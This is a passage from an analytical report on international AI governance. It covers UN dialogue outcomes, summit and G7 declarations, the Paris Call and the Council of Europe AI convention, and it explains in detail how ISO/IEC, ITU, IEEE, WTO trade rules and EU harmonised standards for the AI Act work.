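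UN agencies used the Dialogue to launch an expanded online catalogue of their AI work, which holds more than 1,000 initiatives. For a ministry looking for training or technical help, the catalogue may be the most useful result of the Geneva meeting. At the launch, a UNESCO official counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities and said that only 87 initiatives involved more than one entity, which suggests that UN agencies rarely work together on AI.

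### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar wrote the summary after the session. It reports four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network sets out:

- AI holds significant promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Persistent divides in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them will take sustained investment and shared knowledge and technology.
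- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

Hardly any government would object to these points, partly because a list of convergences can only include what most delegations already accept. The fourth point is also convenient for its authors, who are both ambassadors to the UN.

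Governments did not have to approve the summary, so none of them could block it. This is an advantage at the UN, where the United States has already voted against the members of the scientific panel. But because no government has accepted the summary, ministers can ignore it without breaking a promise, and diplomats who quote it in later negotiations are quoting two colleagues rather than a text that governments agreed to.

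The civil society coalitions had asked for the summary to make a "precautionary approach" the baseline for developing and deploying AI. They also wanted it to call for bans or moratoria on some uses, such as biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and AI systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The four areas of convergence include none of these requests.

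Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among policy specialists later in July. Several participants were optimistic because the panel's report had extended the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Some thought developing countries had gained their first real chance to influence global AI governance. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract and the next steps unclear.

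### What governments have to agree on in 2027

The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed in October 2026, are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because the Assembly also told them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

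This is the first point in the process where governments have to agree on anything. The Assembly did not define "common understanding" or decide how many governments must support one. At the UN, consensus normally means that no member objects strongly enough to ask for a vote. If the co-chairs use that test, one determined government could block a sentence or the whole text. The co-chairs could avoid this by including only what nobody opposes, but the text would probably be very similar to the four areas of convergence from Geneva.

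The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the panel and the Dialogue. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether both continue. The resolution places the review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, four months after the New York session in May. Tanner and colleagues write that the review coincides with the New York session, but the resolution is the better authority, and its timetable makes more sense because governments need time to consider the common understandings before the review.

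It is less clear what happens if the Assembly decides nothing. Participants in the July discussion believed that the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more, and the Assembly fixed a location only for 2026 and 2027. But the Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually" and set no end date, saying only that its continuation "may be considered and decided upon" at the review. Supporters and opponents of the Dialogue could both cite this wording to support their position.

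### Four other routes to a text

Governments have several other ways to produce a text on AI. They differ most in what a government can do when it disagrees.

| Route | Latest result | Governments behind it | Options for a government that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 | Decline to endorse the text |
| G7 | Nine declarations at Évian, June 2026 | Seven | Block the text |
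| Paris Call | Declaration of 9 November 2026 | Nine | Decline to sign |
| US–China talks | Unwritten understandings, November 2026 | Two | Give its own account |

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At each summit, the host government prepares a text with the others, and each country then decides whether to endorse it. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security, while the American vice-president warned at the summit against excessive regulation.

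The United States rejoined the signatories at the most recent summit, in New Delhi, endorsing the declaration along with China and more than 80 other countries. The text called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary initiatives, many of them about access and skills. Successive hosts renamed the event, from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. Over the same period, the number of signatories roughly tripled, and the danger that had prompted the first summit became much less prominent.

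In the G7, consensus means that all seven governments accept the text. The leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, negotiate it in advance, and it can commit members to no more than the most reluctant one will accept. France chaired the G7 in 2026 and, unusually, invited AI executives to the summit in Évian, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. The executives joined the leaders for a working lunch on regulation, networks and infrastructure.

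The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, whose main AI commitments concern children. They promised AI systems suited to the user's age, safety built in from the design stage, and coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The leaders also discussed how to share information about AI incidents and how to secure supply chains. Their texts did not mention the G7's Hiroshima Process, although officials had updated its reporting framework a month earlier. Child protection is also one of the few specific subjects in the Geneva summary. It seems to be the easiest AI risk for governments to agree on, probably because few voters or companies want to argue against it.

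The Paris Call covers the risks on which governments find it harder to agree. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of them joining by video. The declaration in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three main commitments:

1. Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format.
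2. Developers will disclose what their models can do and what the known risks are. They will also have mechanisms to shut down any model operations they control, including during training and internal use.
3. All signatories will share information on serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

This is far more specific than anything in the Geneva summary, but the wording gives developers a lot of discretion. They agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise by carrying on as before. The promise on shutdown mechanisms is firmer. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and that it sets no shared limits on risk.

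The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, with a note that the text was open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both call for quick results on "verification", a word that doesn't appear in the Canadian version. Governments could spend days negotiating that word in a treaty, because it implies that someone checks whether they keep their promises.

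OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the framework, but Google and Meta did not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. These two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, so the framework leaves out the governments with the most direct authority over advanced AI.

After a summit between the United States and China in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account was that the two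 countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks.

If Bessent's account is right, this is one of the most important understandings on AI so far, and it concerns military AI, which the UN Dialogue may not discuss. But without a text, nobody can tell what counts as being involved in a decision, and either government can later describe the conversation differently. A written agreement may not have been possible in November. The incident channel could prove more valuable than the understanding, because officials can use it to prevent a misunderstanding without first agreeing on principles.

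### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the exception because it will be legally binding. Parties must ensure that the public sector's use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide for human oversight, promote AI literacy and make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, as RTR explains. Other chapters cover legal remedies and risk management. The convention includes a limited exemption for national security.

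A government that signs a treaty only states its intention to join. It consents to be bound when it ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include Canada, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it by then, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

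The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of at least three months, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU has ratified it but is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. If all four came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027. No individual state has ratified it more than two years after it opened for signature, which suggests that few governments are in a hurry to do so.

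### Why more parties usually means weaker wording

The treaty's rules on private companies show how wording weakens. Under Article 3, in the text published by the Council of the EU, each party "shall apply" the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party is only required to "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take other measures, and it must declare which it will do.

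RTR notes that the coverage of private actors remained controversial until the final negotiations, in which the United States and several other non-members took part. Governments with opposite views could accept the same article because it offered a choice between two options. Three parties had filed declarations by October 2026. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, which already binds companies. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it did not specify.

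Companies have legal duties in the 27 EU countries. A treaty with 21 signatories would require each government to take some action on companies, but would largely let it decide what action to take. After a meeting of 163 delegations, the co-chairs could report only that human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", and they did not say who must consider them.

The number of parties is only one cause. Unlike the other forums, the EU can pass laws by majority vote and has a court to enforce them. Only nine governments back the Paris Call, yet its commitments are voluntary. But when every government has to agree, each additional one may raise another objection, and the easiest way to resolve it is to add an option or a qualifier, or to remove the disputed text.

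Supporters of weak universal texts argue that these texts make stronger ones easier to agree later. The best evidence is what followed the UN's Global Digital Compact. The compact was not binding, and governments could easily accept its promise of a panel and a dialogue because it left the details for later. Less than two years afterwards, the panel had published a report and governments from most of the world had met to discuss it. Campaigners also build on earlier texts. When the civil society coalitions called for bans on some uses of AI, they cited a 2024 General Assembly resolution that governments had adopted by consensus.

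The Paris Call made a similar argument, that earlier efforts had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". It listed the Hiroshima Process, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, the G7 meeting in Évian, a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that leaders from more than 20 countries asked in that last text for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France had not signed it at the time of that report, but seven weeks later its president hosted a meeting that went further.

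The list of earlier efforts is weaker evidence than it looks, because diplomats routinely credit earlier texts whether or not these made any difference. All the efforts they named came from small or medium-sized groups, so the list supports the view that one voluntary text can lead to another, but not that universal texts do. No universal text on AI has yet led to a binding one.

Even so, small groups can't replace a universal forum. Nine governments can write a more precise text, but the other 184 UN members have no reason to feel bound by it, and most of them will use AI systems they had no part in developing. The main drawback of including everyone is delay. The first session in Geneva came 22 months after the Compact, and governments will not have common understandings until at least ten months after that.

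## How an international technical standard for AI is written

ISO and IEC put their standards to a vote, so a country that objects can be outvoted, whereas one determined government can hold up a sentence in a G7 text. The *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the procedure for all ISO and IEC committees, including SC 42, the joint committee on AI. A new edition came into force on 5 October 2026. In a letter to ISO's committees, *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, Rossi (2026) says it replaces several overlapping sets of rules, including a separate one for information technology.

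### From proposal to publication

Most projects go through six stages. The "participating members" in the table are the national bodies that have signed up to work and vote in the committee.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, or another body with the right to do so, proposes a project | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and at least five nominate experts | 12-week ballot |
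| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Consensus in the group | No fixed length |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments | Consensus among participating members, in the chair's judgment | 8 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry vote | All national bodies vote and comment | At least two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
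| Final vote | All national bodies vote on a text that can no longer change technically | The same two thresholds | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct any errors and publish | None | Up to 6 weeks |

A company can't propose a project itself, so it has to persuade its national body, or an outside organisation with the right kind of liaison status, to propose it. If a subject isn't mature enough for a proposal, the committee can first study it as a preliminary item for up to 24 months.

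In the drafting stages, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide whether an objection meets that test. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto. If the chair doubts that a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the question. The results of the enquiry and final votes depend only on the vote counts.

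The proposal ballot, one round of comments and the two later votes take 38 weeks, or about nine months, but a project can easily last more than three years. Most of the remaining time goes into drafting and answering comments, since the committee must respond to every one. Shorter ballots would therefore save little time. The chair can already skip the committee draft if the experts agree on the text, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without needing technical changes goes straight to publication.

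### A vote with numbers

Suppose SC 42, which had 49 participating members in September 2025, holds an enquiry vote on a standard for testing AI agents. Five members abstain and two vote against without giving technical reasons, so those seven aren't counted. Of the other 42, 30 vote in favour, which is 71% and therefore more than two-thirds.

Fourteen national bodies from outside the committee also vote, ten in favour and four against. There are now 56 valid votes, of which 16, or 29%, are negative, so the draft fails. If two of the opponents had voted in favour instead, exactly a quarter would have been negative and the draft would have passed.

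The limit on negative votes can be harder to meet than the two-thirds majority. If all 49 participating members vote and nobody else does, 33 votes in favour are enough for the majority, but 13 votes against block the draft, so it needs 37 in favour. Neither the United States nor China can block a standard alone, but either could with a dozen allies.

SC 42's parent committee held a contested vote of this kind on ISO/IEC 29500, a file format for office documents. Quality Digest reported that the draft failed in September 2007. National bodies then met to deal with the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. In the end, 75% of participating members voted in favour, and 14% of all national votes were negative. Under the current rules, a committee whose draft fails the enquiry vote can revise it and vote again, return to an earlier stage, try for a less formal type of document or cancel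 the project.

### ISO/IEC 42001 from start to finish

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to control its AI. It took just over four years from the first advisory group to publication:

- October 2019: SC 42 sets up an advisory group on such a standard, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.
- April 2020: The committee approves a justification study, an extra step for management system standards.
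- 26 August 2020: The project begins, by the dates in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).
- October 2020: SC 42 approves the project plan and assigns it to the working group on foundational standards.
- 9 November 2022: The text reaches the draft stage.
- 26 August 2023: The project's due date passes, as iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023) shows.
- 22 September 2023: The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), bears this date.
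- 18 December 2023: ISO and IEC publish the standard.

The project lasted almost 40 months, nearly four more than planned. This doesn't seem unusual, since ISO/IEC 42001 took 26 months to reach the draft stage and SC 42's later standard on human oversight took 27 to reach its enquiry vote.

The 2026 rules are stricter about delays. ISO and IEC now automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the enquiry stage after 30 months or the final approval stage after 36, although a committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 came four weeks after the 36-month mark, so the project would probably have needed an extension under these rules.

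OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the text reached the draft stage. The standard didn't become obsolete, because it covers how an organisation runs its AI work, not what a particular model can do or how it behaves. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (2024), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that an organisation seeking certification must work out which internal and external issues affect its management system, what interested parties expect and what role it plays, for example as a provider or a user. It must also adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

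The standard sets no minimum level of safety for any model, so a company could follow it carefully, decide that a serious risk was acceptable and release the model anyway.

### How ITU and IEEE approve standards

ITU's standardisation arm, ITU-T, has two approval routes. Most technical texts go through the faster one, the Alternative Approval Process. Once a study group (ITU-T's equivalent of a committee) judges a text ready, member states and member companies have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a point of substance, the text becomes an ITU standard. Otherwise, the experts revise it and open another three-week review, or the study group considers it at its next meeting, where it passes unless more than one of the member states present opposes it.

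Texts with policy or regulatory implications go through the slower Traditional Approval Process. ITU consults its member states for at least three months, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree that the study group may consider the text for approval. At the study group's meeting, the states must approve it without opposition. Companies can help write the text but have no say in its approval.

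The choice of route therefore determines whether a single government has a veto. A company proposing a standard for facial recognition cameras may see it as purely technical, while a government worried about surveillance has good reason to argue that it has policy implications.

At IEEE, a group of individuals or entities forms to vote on each draft. At least 75% of the group must return ballots, and at least 75% of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. If 80 people in a group of 100 return ballots and eight of them abstain, at least 54 of the remaining 72 must support the draft. The drafters then respond to comments and send out changes and unresolved objections for another round of voting. Finally, IEEE's standards board checks that the drafters have followed the rules. A draft with enough support from engineers or companies can pass even if governments oppose it.

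### What AI standards cover

AI standards differ widely in what they specify, and people often assume they specify more than they do. The table gives an example of each main type.

| What it fixes | Example | What it provides or requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Common definitions of AI terms | What anyone should do with an AI system |
| Management process | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Policies, responsibilities, assessments and audits in an organisation | How safe or accurate a system must be |
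| Risk process | ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on how to identify, analyse and treat risks | Which risks are acceptable; it contains no binding requirements |
| Test method | ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | Ways to measure and compare systems that sort data into classes | A pass mark, and how to test systems that write text or act as agents |
| Interoperability | ITU-T Y.3172 (2019) | A common architecture for machine learning in telecommunications networks | Which model to use and how well it must perform |

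Even the test-method standard doesn't set a passing score. Legislators, buyers or the company itself have to set one. SC 42 is now extending its work on TS 4213 to other AI tasks.

The committee has grown quickly. The first row below comes from an archived ISO committee page, the second from *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (Diab, 2023), and the third from the business plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

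| Date | Published | In work | Participating members | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 16 |
| October 2023 | 20 | 39 | 37 | 23 |
| September 2025 | 40 | 61 | 49 | 26 |

In the year to September 2025, SC 42 published eight documents and took on 17 new projects. To finish 61 projects within three years, it would have to publish about 20 a year. It has written training modules for its editors and set up a group to improve proposals, but these measures look small compared with the backlog, and some projects may well run out of time under the new rules.

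None of the projects named in the business plan deals specifically with the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or hacking without human help. The closest projects concern risks in generative AI, resilience, incident reporting and the testing of AI systems in general. One working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) for five or more years ahead. The committee has nearer-term plans for agents, including work on data management for agents within 12 months, and it wants to identify further agent projects within 36 months.

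None of the proposals that ISO (2026) listed in August 2026 as out for a vote or just voted on was about dangerous capabilities, and none came from SC 42. They included proposals on AI in space systems, AI for tourism data, and, from the committee on distributed ledgers, a framework for trustworthy agents.

Caution is reasonable because few organisations have experience testing for these capabilities, and their methods keep changing. A public standard also can't contain the most sensitive test questions, because they might help an attacker and developers could train their models to pass them. A standard could still set rules for how evaluators choose tasks, how much effort they put into drawing out a model's full abilities, and how they report the results.

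### Three years is a long time in AI

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of software task that AI systems can complete would double ten times during a 36-month project, increasing by a factor of about 1,000. At seven months, the slower end of the UN Panel's range, it would double about five times, increasing by a factor of about 35.

If AI systems can complete tasks that take an expert one hour when national bodies approve a project, then three years later, at the faster rate, they could complete tasks that take an expert about six months of full-time work. At the slower rate, they could complete tasks that take most of a working week. The trend may not last that long, and it mainly concerns software. But even the slower rate would make it hard for a committee to standardise a test.

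A test method has to specify the tasks evaluators give a system and how they score the results. If the committee chooses one-hour tasks, the leading models may all get nearly full marks by the time the standard comes out. Longer tasks also need different equipment, such as realistic computer networks in which an agent can work for days. A process standard stays useful longer, because "assess the risks before release" is still sensible advice when the risks have changed. But a process standard that relies on a person reviewing each action will stop working if an agent takes thousands of actions an hour.

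SC 42's roadmap for testing standards puts an introduction to AI testing, and a part on machine learning systems that don't keep learning, about three years ahead. A part on systems that keep learning is at least five years away.

A standard could cover only the stable parts of an AI test, such as how to choose tasks, measure uncertainty and report results. The tasks could be kept outside the standard, where a separate group would replace them every few months. ISO and IEC rules already allow a committee to maintain a standard as a database, or to appoint a maintenance agency for a document that needs frequent changes. Either arrangement seems to suit AI tests better than revising the whole text each time.

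ISO and IEC also publish types of document that are quicker to produce. All three in the table skip the enquiry vote and need only an eight-week ballot among the committee's participating members.

| Document | Purpose | Majority needed to publish | Can it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Specification | A subject that is still developing | Two-thirds | Yes |
| Publicly Available Specification | An urgent market need | Simple majority | Yes, but it lasts six years at most |
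| Technical Report | Information, such as a survey of current practice | Simple majority | No |

A Publicly Available Specification could be especially useful for AI, because a committee can adopt a document that another organisation has already published. The committee's chair can start the ballot on adopting it without first asking the members. If a group of AI safety institutes published a good method for testing agents, SC 42 could publish it as an official document within months. However, the check on quality and support is weaker, since national bodies outside the committee don't vote. The rules also allow competing specifications on the same subject, so companies might choose whichever is easiest to meet.

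A faster type of document, such as a Technical Specification, doesn't guarantee a fast project, because the experts still have to agree on what to write. SC 42 agreed in 2021 to ballot a project on controllability, which led to a Technical Specification only in 2024.

### Who takes part

SC 42 has more than 800 experts from 75 national bodies. About 250 of the experts attend its main meetings, half of them online. The number of national bodies grew from 60 in October 2023 to 75 in September 2025, and about a third were from developing countries on both dates.

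They have a much smaller share of the leading positions. The business plan lists 19 posts, including the chair, the committee manager and the heads of the working groups. People from the United States and Ireland hold four each, Japan has three and the United Kingdom two. China and South Africa have one each, and people from Australia, France, Italy and Switzerland hold the other four. These posts matter because the leaders judge whether there is consensus and decide how to handle objections.

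Companies' influence is harder to judge, because the plan counts experts without breaking them down by employer. The system does favour firms that can afford to take part, since somebody has to pay for an expert's time over three years of drafting. A company whose products the standard will affect has a strong reason to pay. A charity or a small country's standards body may have to choose one or two of the 61 projects.

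Civil society organisations can take part as liaisons, which comment on drafts but don't vote. Of the 28 outside organisations that ISO lists for SC 42, only three clearly represent consumers, workers or civil society: Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. A fourth, the Partnership on AI, includes both companies and non-profits. Most of the others are industry groups, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations. The Center for Not-for-Profit Law is in the lowest category of liaison, so it can help draft documents in a working group but can't propose or lead a project.

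Defenders of the system reply that national committees and open comment correct for this imbalance. ISO says that during the enquiry vote, national bodies make the draft available to the widest possible range of people and organisations in their country and base the national vote on their comments. India's standards body, BIS, has a mirror committee on AI that gives the country's view on SC 42's texts from the committee draft onwards. A consumer group that can't afford to send an expert abroad can still work through a committee like this. Each country also has one vote, so Rwanda's vote counts as much as that of the United States.

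The reply is fair about voting but applies much less to drafting. Experts have often worked on a text for more than two years before the enquiry vote, and by then it's much easier to correct a clause than to add a subject they left out. In Europe, where standards can help companies comply with the AI Act, drafts stay confidential until the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A national committee also corrects an imbalance only if its own membership is balanced. In a country with few AI specialists, the committee may depend on the same large companies that already have experts in the working group.

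ISO, IEC and ITU promised more inclusive participation in their Seoul Statement of December 2025. Funding experts from poorer countries and civil society would probably widen participation more than another round of open comment, provided that the funding lets them attend from the time the working group starts writing.

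## How a voluntary standard gains legal and commercial force

Governments, customers and courts can make people follow ISO and IEC standards, although ISO and IEC themselves can't. Trade law may in turn require governments to start from the international standard when they regulate a product.

### What trade law requires of governments

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had 166 members when its secretariat published *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report on AI and trade. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* sets its rules on standards. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a mandatory rule for a product must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the rule if that standard exists or is nearly finished. The government may depart from the standard only if following it would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve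 a legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem.

If a government's rule follows the standard and serves one of the objectives named in the Agreement, such as health, safety, national security or the environment, other members must presume that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise. A government that departs from the standard, or regulates where none exists, must publish an early notice, notify the other members, and take their comments into account if the rule may significantly affect trade.

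Governments usually raise complaints in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade before they start a formal dispute. A government that wants to discuss another member's rule gives at least 14 days' notice, under the procedure in WTO (2017), a compilation of the committee's decisions. Governments have already notified the committee of AI measures.

Many AI laws aim to prevent discrimination or protect privacy, but human rights are not among the named objectives. The list is open-ended, so a government can still defend such a law as legitimate. However, the presumption covers only the named objectives, so the government gains less from following an international standard in those parts of the law.

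The Agreement doesn't list the organisations whose standards count. It defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2000, the committee added six principles for developing international standards:

- transparency
- openness
- impartiality and consensus
- effectiveness and relevance
- coherence
- attention to the needs of developing countries

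Transparency means that interested parties in all WTO members can easily find out what a standards body is working on and have enough time to comment in writing, according to the wording reproduced in *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?*, a bilingual page by the Chinese standards committee SAC/TC 265.

ISO, IEC and ITU easily fit the definition. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write standards for the AI Act, are regional because only some countries can join. IEEE is harder to classify because it has no national members, and whether it qualifies depends on how open its procedures are. The Agreement also covers standards adopted without consensus, so a country probably can't ignore an ISO standard just because it was outvoted.

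The Agreement has three large exceptions. Developing countries don't have to base their rules on international standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. The Agreement also doesn't cover services or what governments buy for their own use, which falls under a separate WTO agreement on procurement.

The exclusion of services matters most for AI. A surgical robot is a product, but a chatbot that runs on servers abroad looks more like a service, which falls under a different WTO agreement, GATS. For this reason, *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* examines the EU's AI Act under both agreements. 고 (2026), an official at South Korea's trade ministry, argues in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that governments designed the rules on technical barriers for tangible goods that stay the same after sale, while AI combines goods and services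 and keeps changing. Trade law therefore gives AI standards the most force in products such as cars and medical devices, and much less in the general-purpose models that worry safety researchers.

### How the EU AI Act uses standards

Legislation can give a standard force more directly. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act describes these requirements in general terms, and providers can look to harmonised standards for the detail.

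The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. European national standards bodies then comment and vote. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A July 2026 decision on standards for digital product passports also starts the presumption on the day of publication (European Commission, 2026).

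Companies may comply in some other way, but without the presumption they must show that their own method meets the law. A small company is unlikely to choose this. For some products, a harmonised standard also makes it cheaper to reach the market, because the manufacturer can use it instead of hiring an outside body to check the product.

JTC 21's first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act obliges providers of high-risk AI to have. It took more than three years from the Commission's request to take effect:

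- **May 2023:** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, according to ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025), a paper by the International Chamber of Commerce. The AI Act enters into force 15 months later.
- **30 October 2025:** The draft goes out for public enquiry, seven weeks after its due date, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* shows.
- **11 June 2026:** The formal vote closes, by the date in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
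- **July 2026:** CEN and CENELEC publish the standard and announce it in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).
- **14 October 2026:** The standard takes effect as a harmonised standard, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

The last date is presumably the date of the citation in the Official Journal. BSI, the British standards body, was already advertising a presumption of conformity on 23 July, in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). A company that took this literally would have relied on legal protection about 12 weeks early, but it would have come to no harm because the EU had by then postponed the obligations themselves.

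### How far Europe could reuse ISO/IEC texts

Under the WTO agreement's code of practice, standards bodies are to base their standards on international ones where these exist. For AI management, that would have meant using ISO/IEC 42001, as businesses wanted Europe to do. ICC argued that regional standards should be identical to ISO/IEC standards wherever possible, because small differences raise costs.

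JTC 21 nevertheless wrote its own text. BSI (2026) explains why by comparing the requirements of Article 17 with what a company would already have if it followed ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

| Article 17 demands | ISO 9001 provides | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design controls and testing for each AI system | General rules on developing products | Requirements for processes; the company selects its controls |
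| Procedures for managing data | Nothing | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring of systems after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's own performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Nothing |

ISO/IEC 42001 partly covers three of the six elements, but none in the form the Act requires. The largest difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company select its controls, whereas the Act makes certain procedures compulsory for every provider. "Quality" in ISO's vocabulary also depends on how well something meets requirements, including those of customers, while in EN 18286 it means compliance with the law, as adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

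The EU has a good defence if another WTO member complains that a European AI standard departs from the international one. The WTO's Code of Good Practice lets a standards body depart from an international standard that offers an "insufficient level of protection", and a standard with no incident reporting seems to fit that description.

Companies can still reuse much of their earlier work. BSI says EN 18286 includes a mapping for organisations that already follow ISO/IEC 42001, which Europe has also adopted separately. For logging, JTC 21 is working from the text of ISO/IEC 24970 instead of writing its own. What an AI system should record varies less between legal systems than a company's duties to the authorities do, so joint standards probably work best for logging.

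### Late standards delayed the law

The AI Act's main obligations for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EN 18286 came out only weeks before that date, and other standards that companies needed were unfinished. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

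The new date for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, is 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation lists late standards as one reason for the delay, along with late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. As a fallback, EU law lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications", but these were late too. In talks on other product laws, the Council of the EU has also taken the position that common specifications should be used only when harmonised standards are unavailable.

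*Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the Commission first proposed starting the obligations six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support was available, with the dates above as the latest possible ones. JTC 21's progress could then have helped determine when the law began to protect people, and companies that preferred to comply later would have had a reason to draft slowly. The fixed dates in the final regulation are better in this respect, because slow drafting no longer delays the obligations unless legislators postpone them again.

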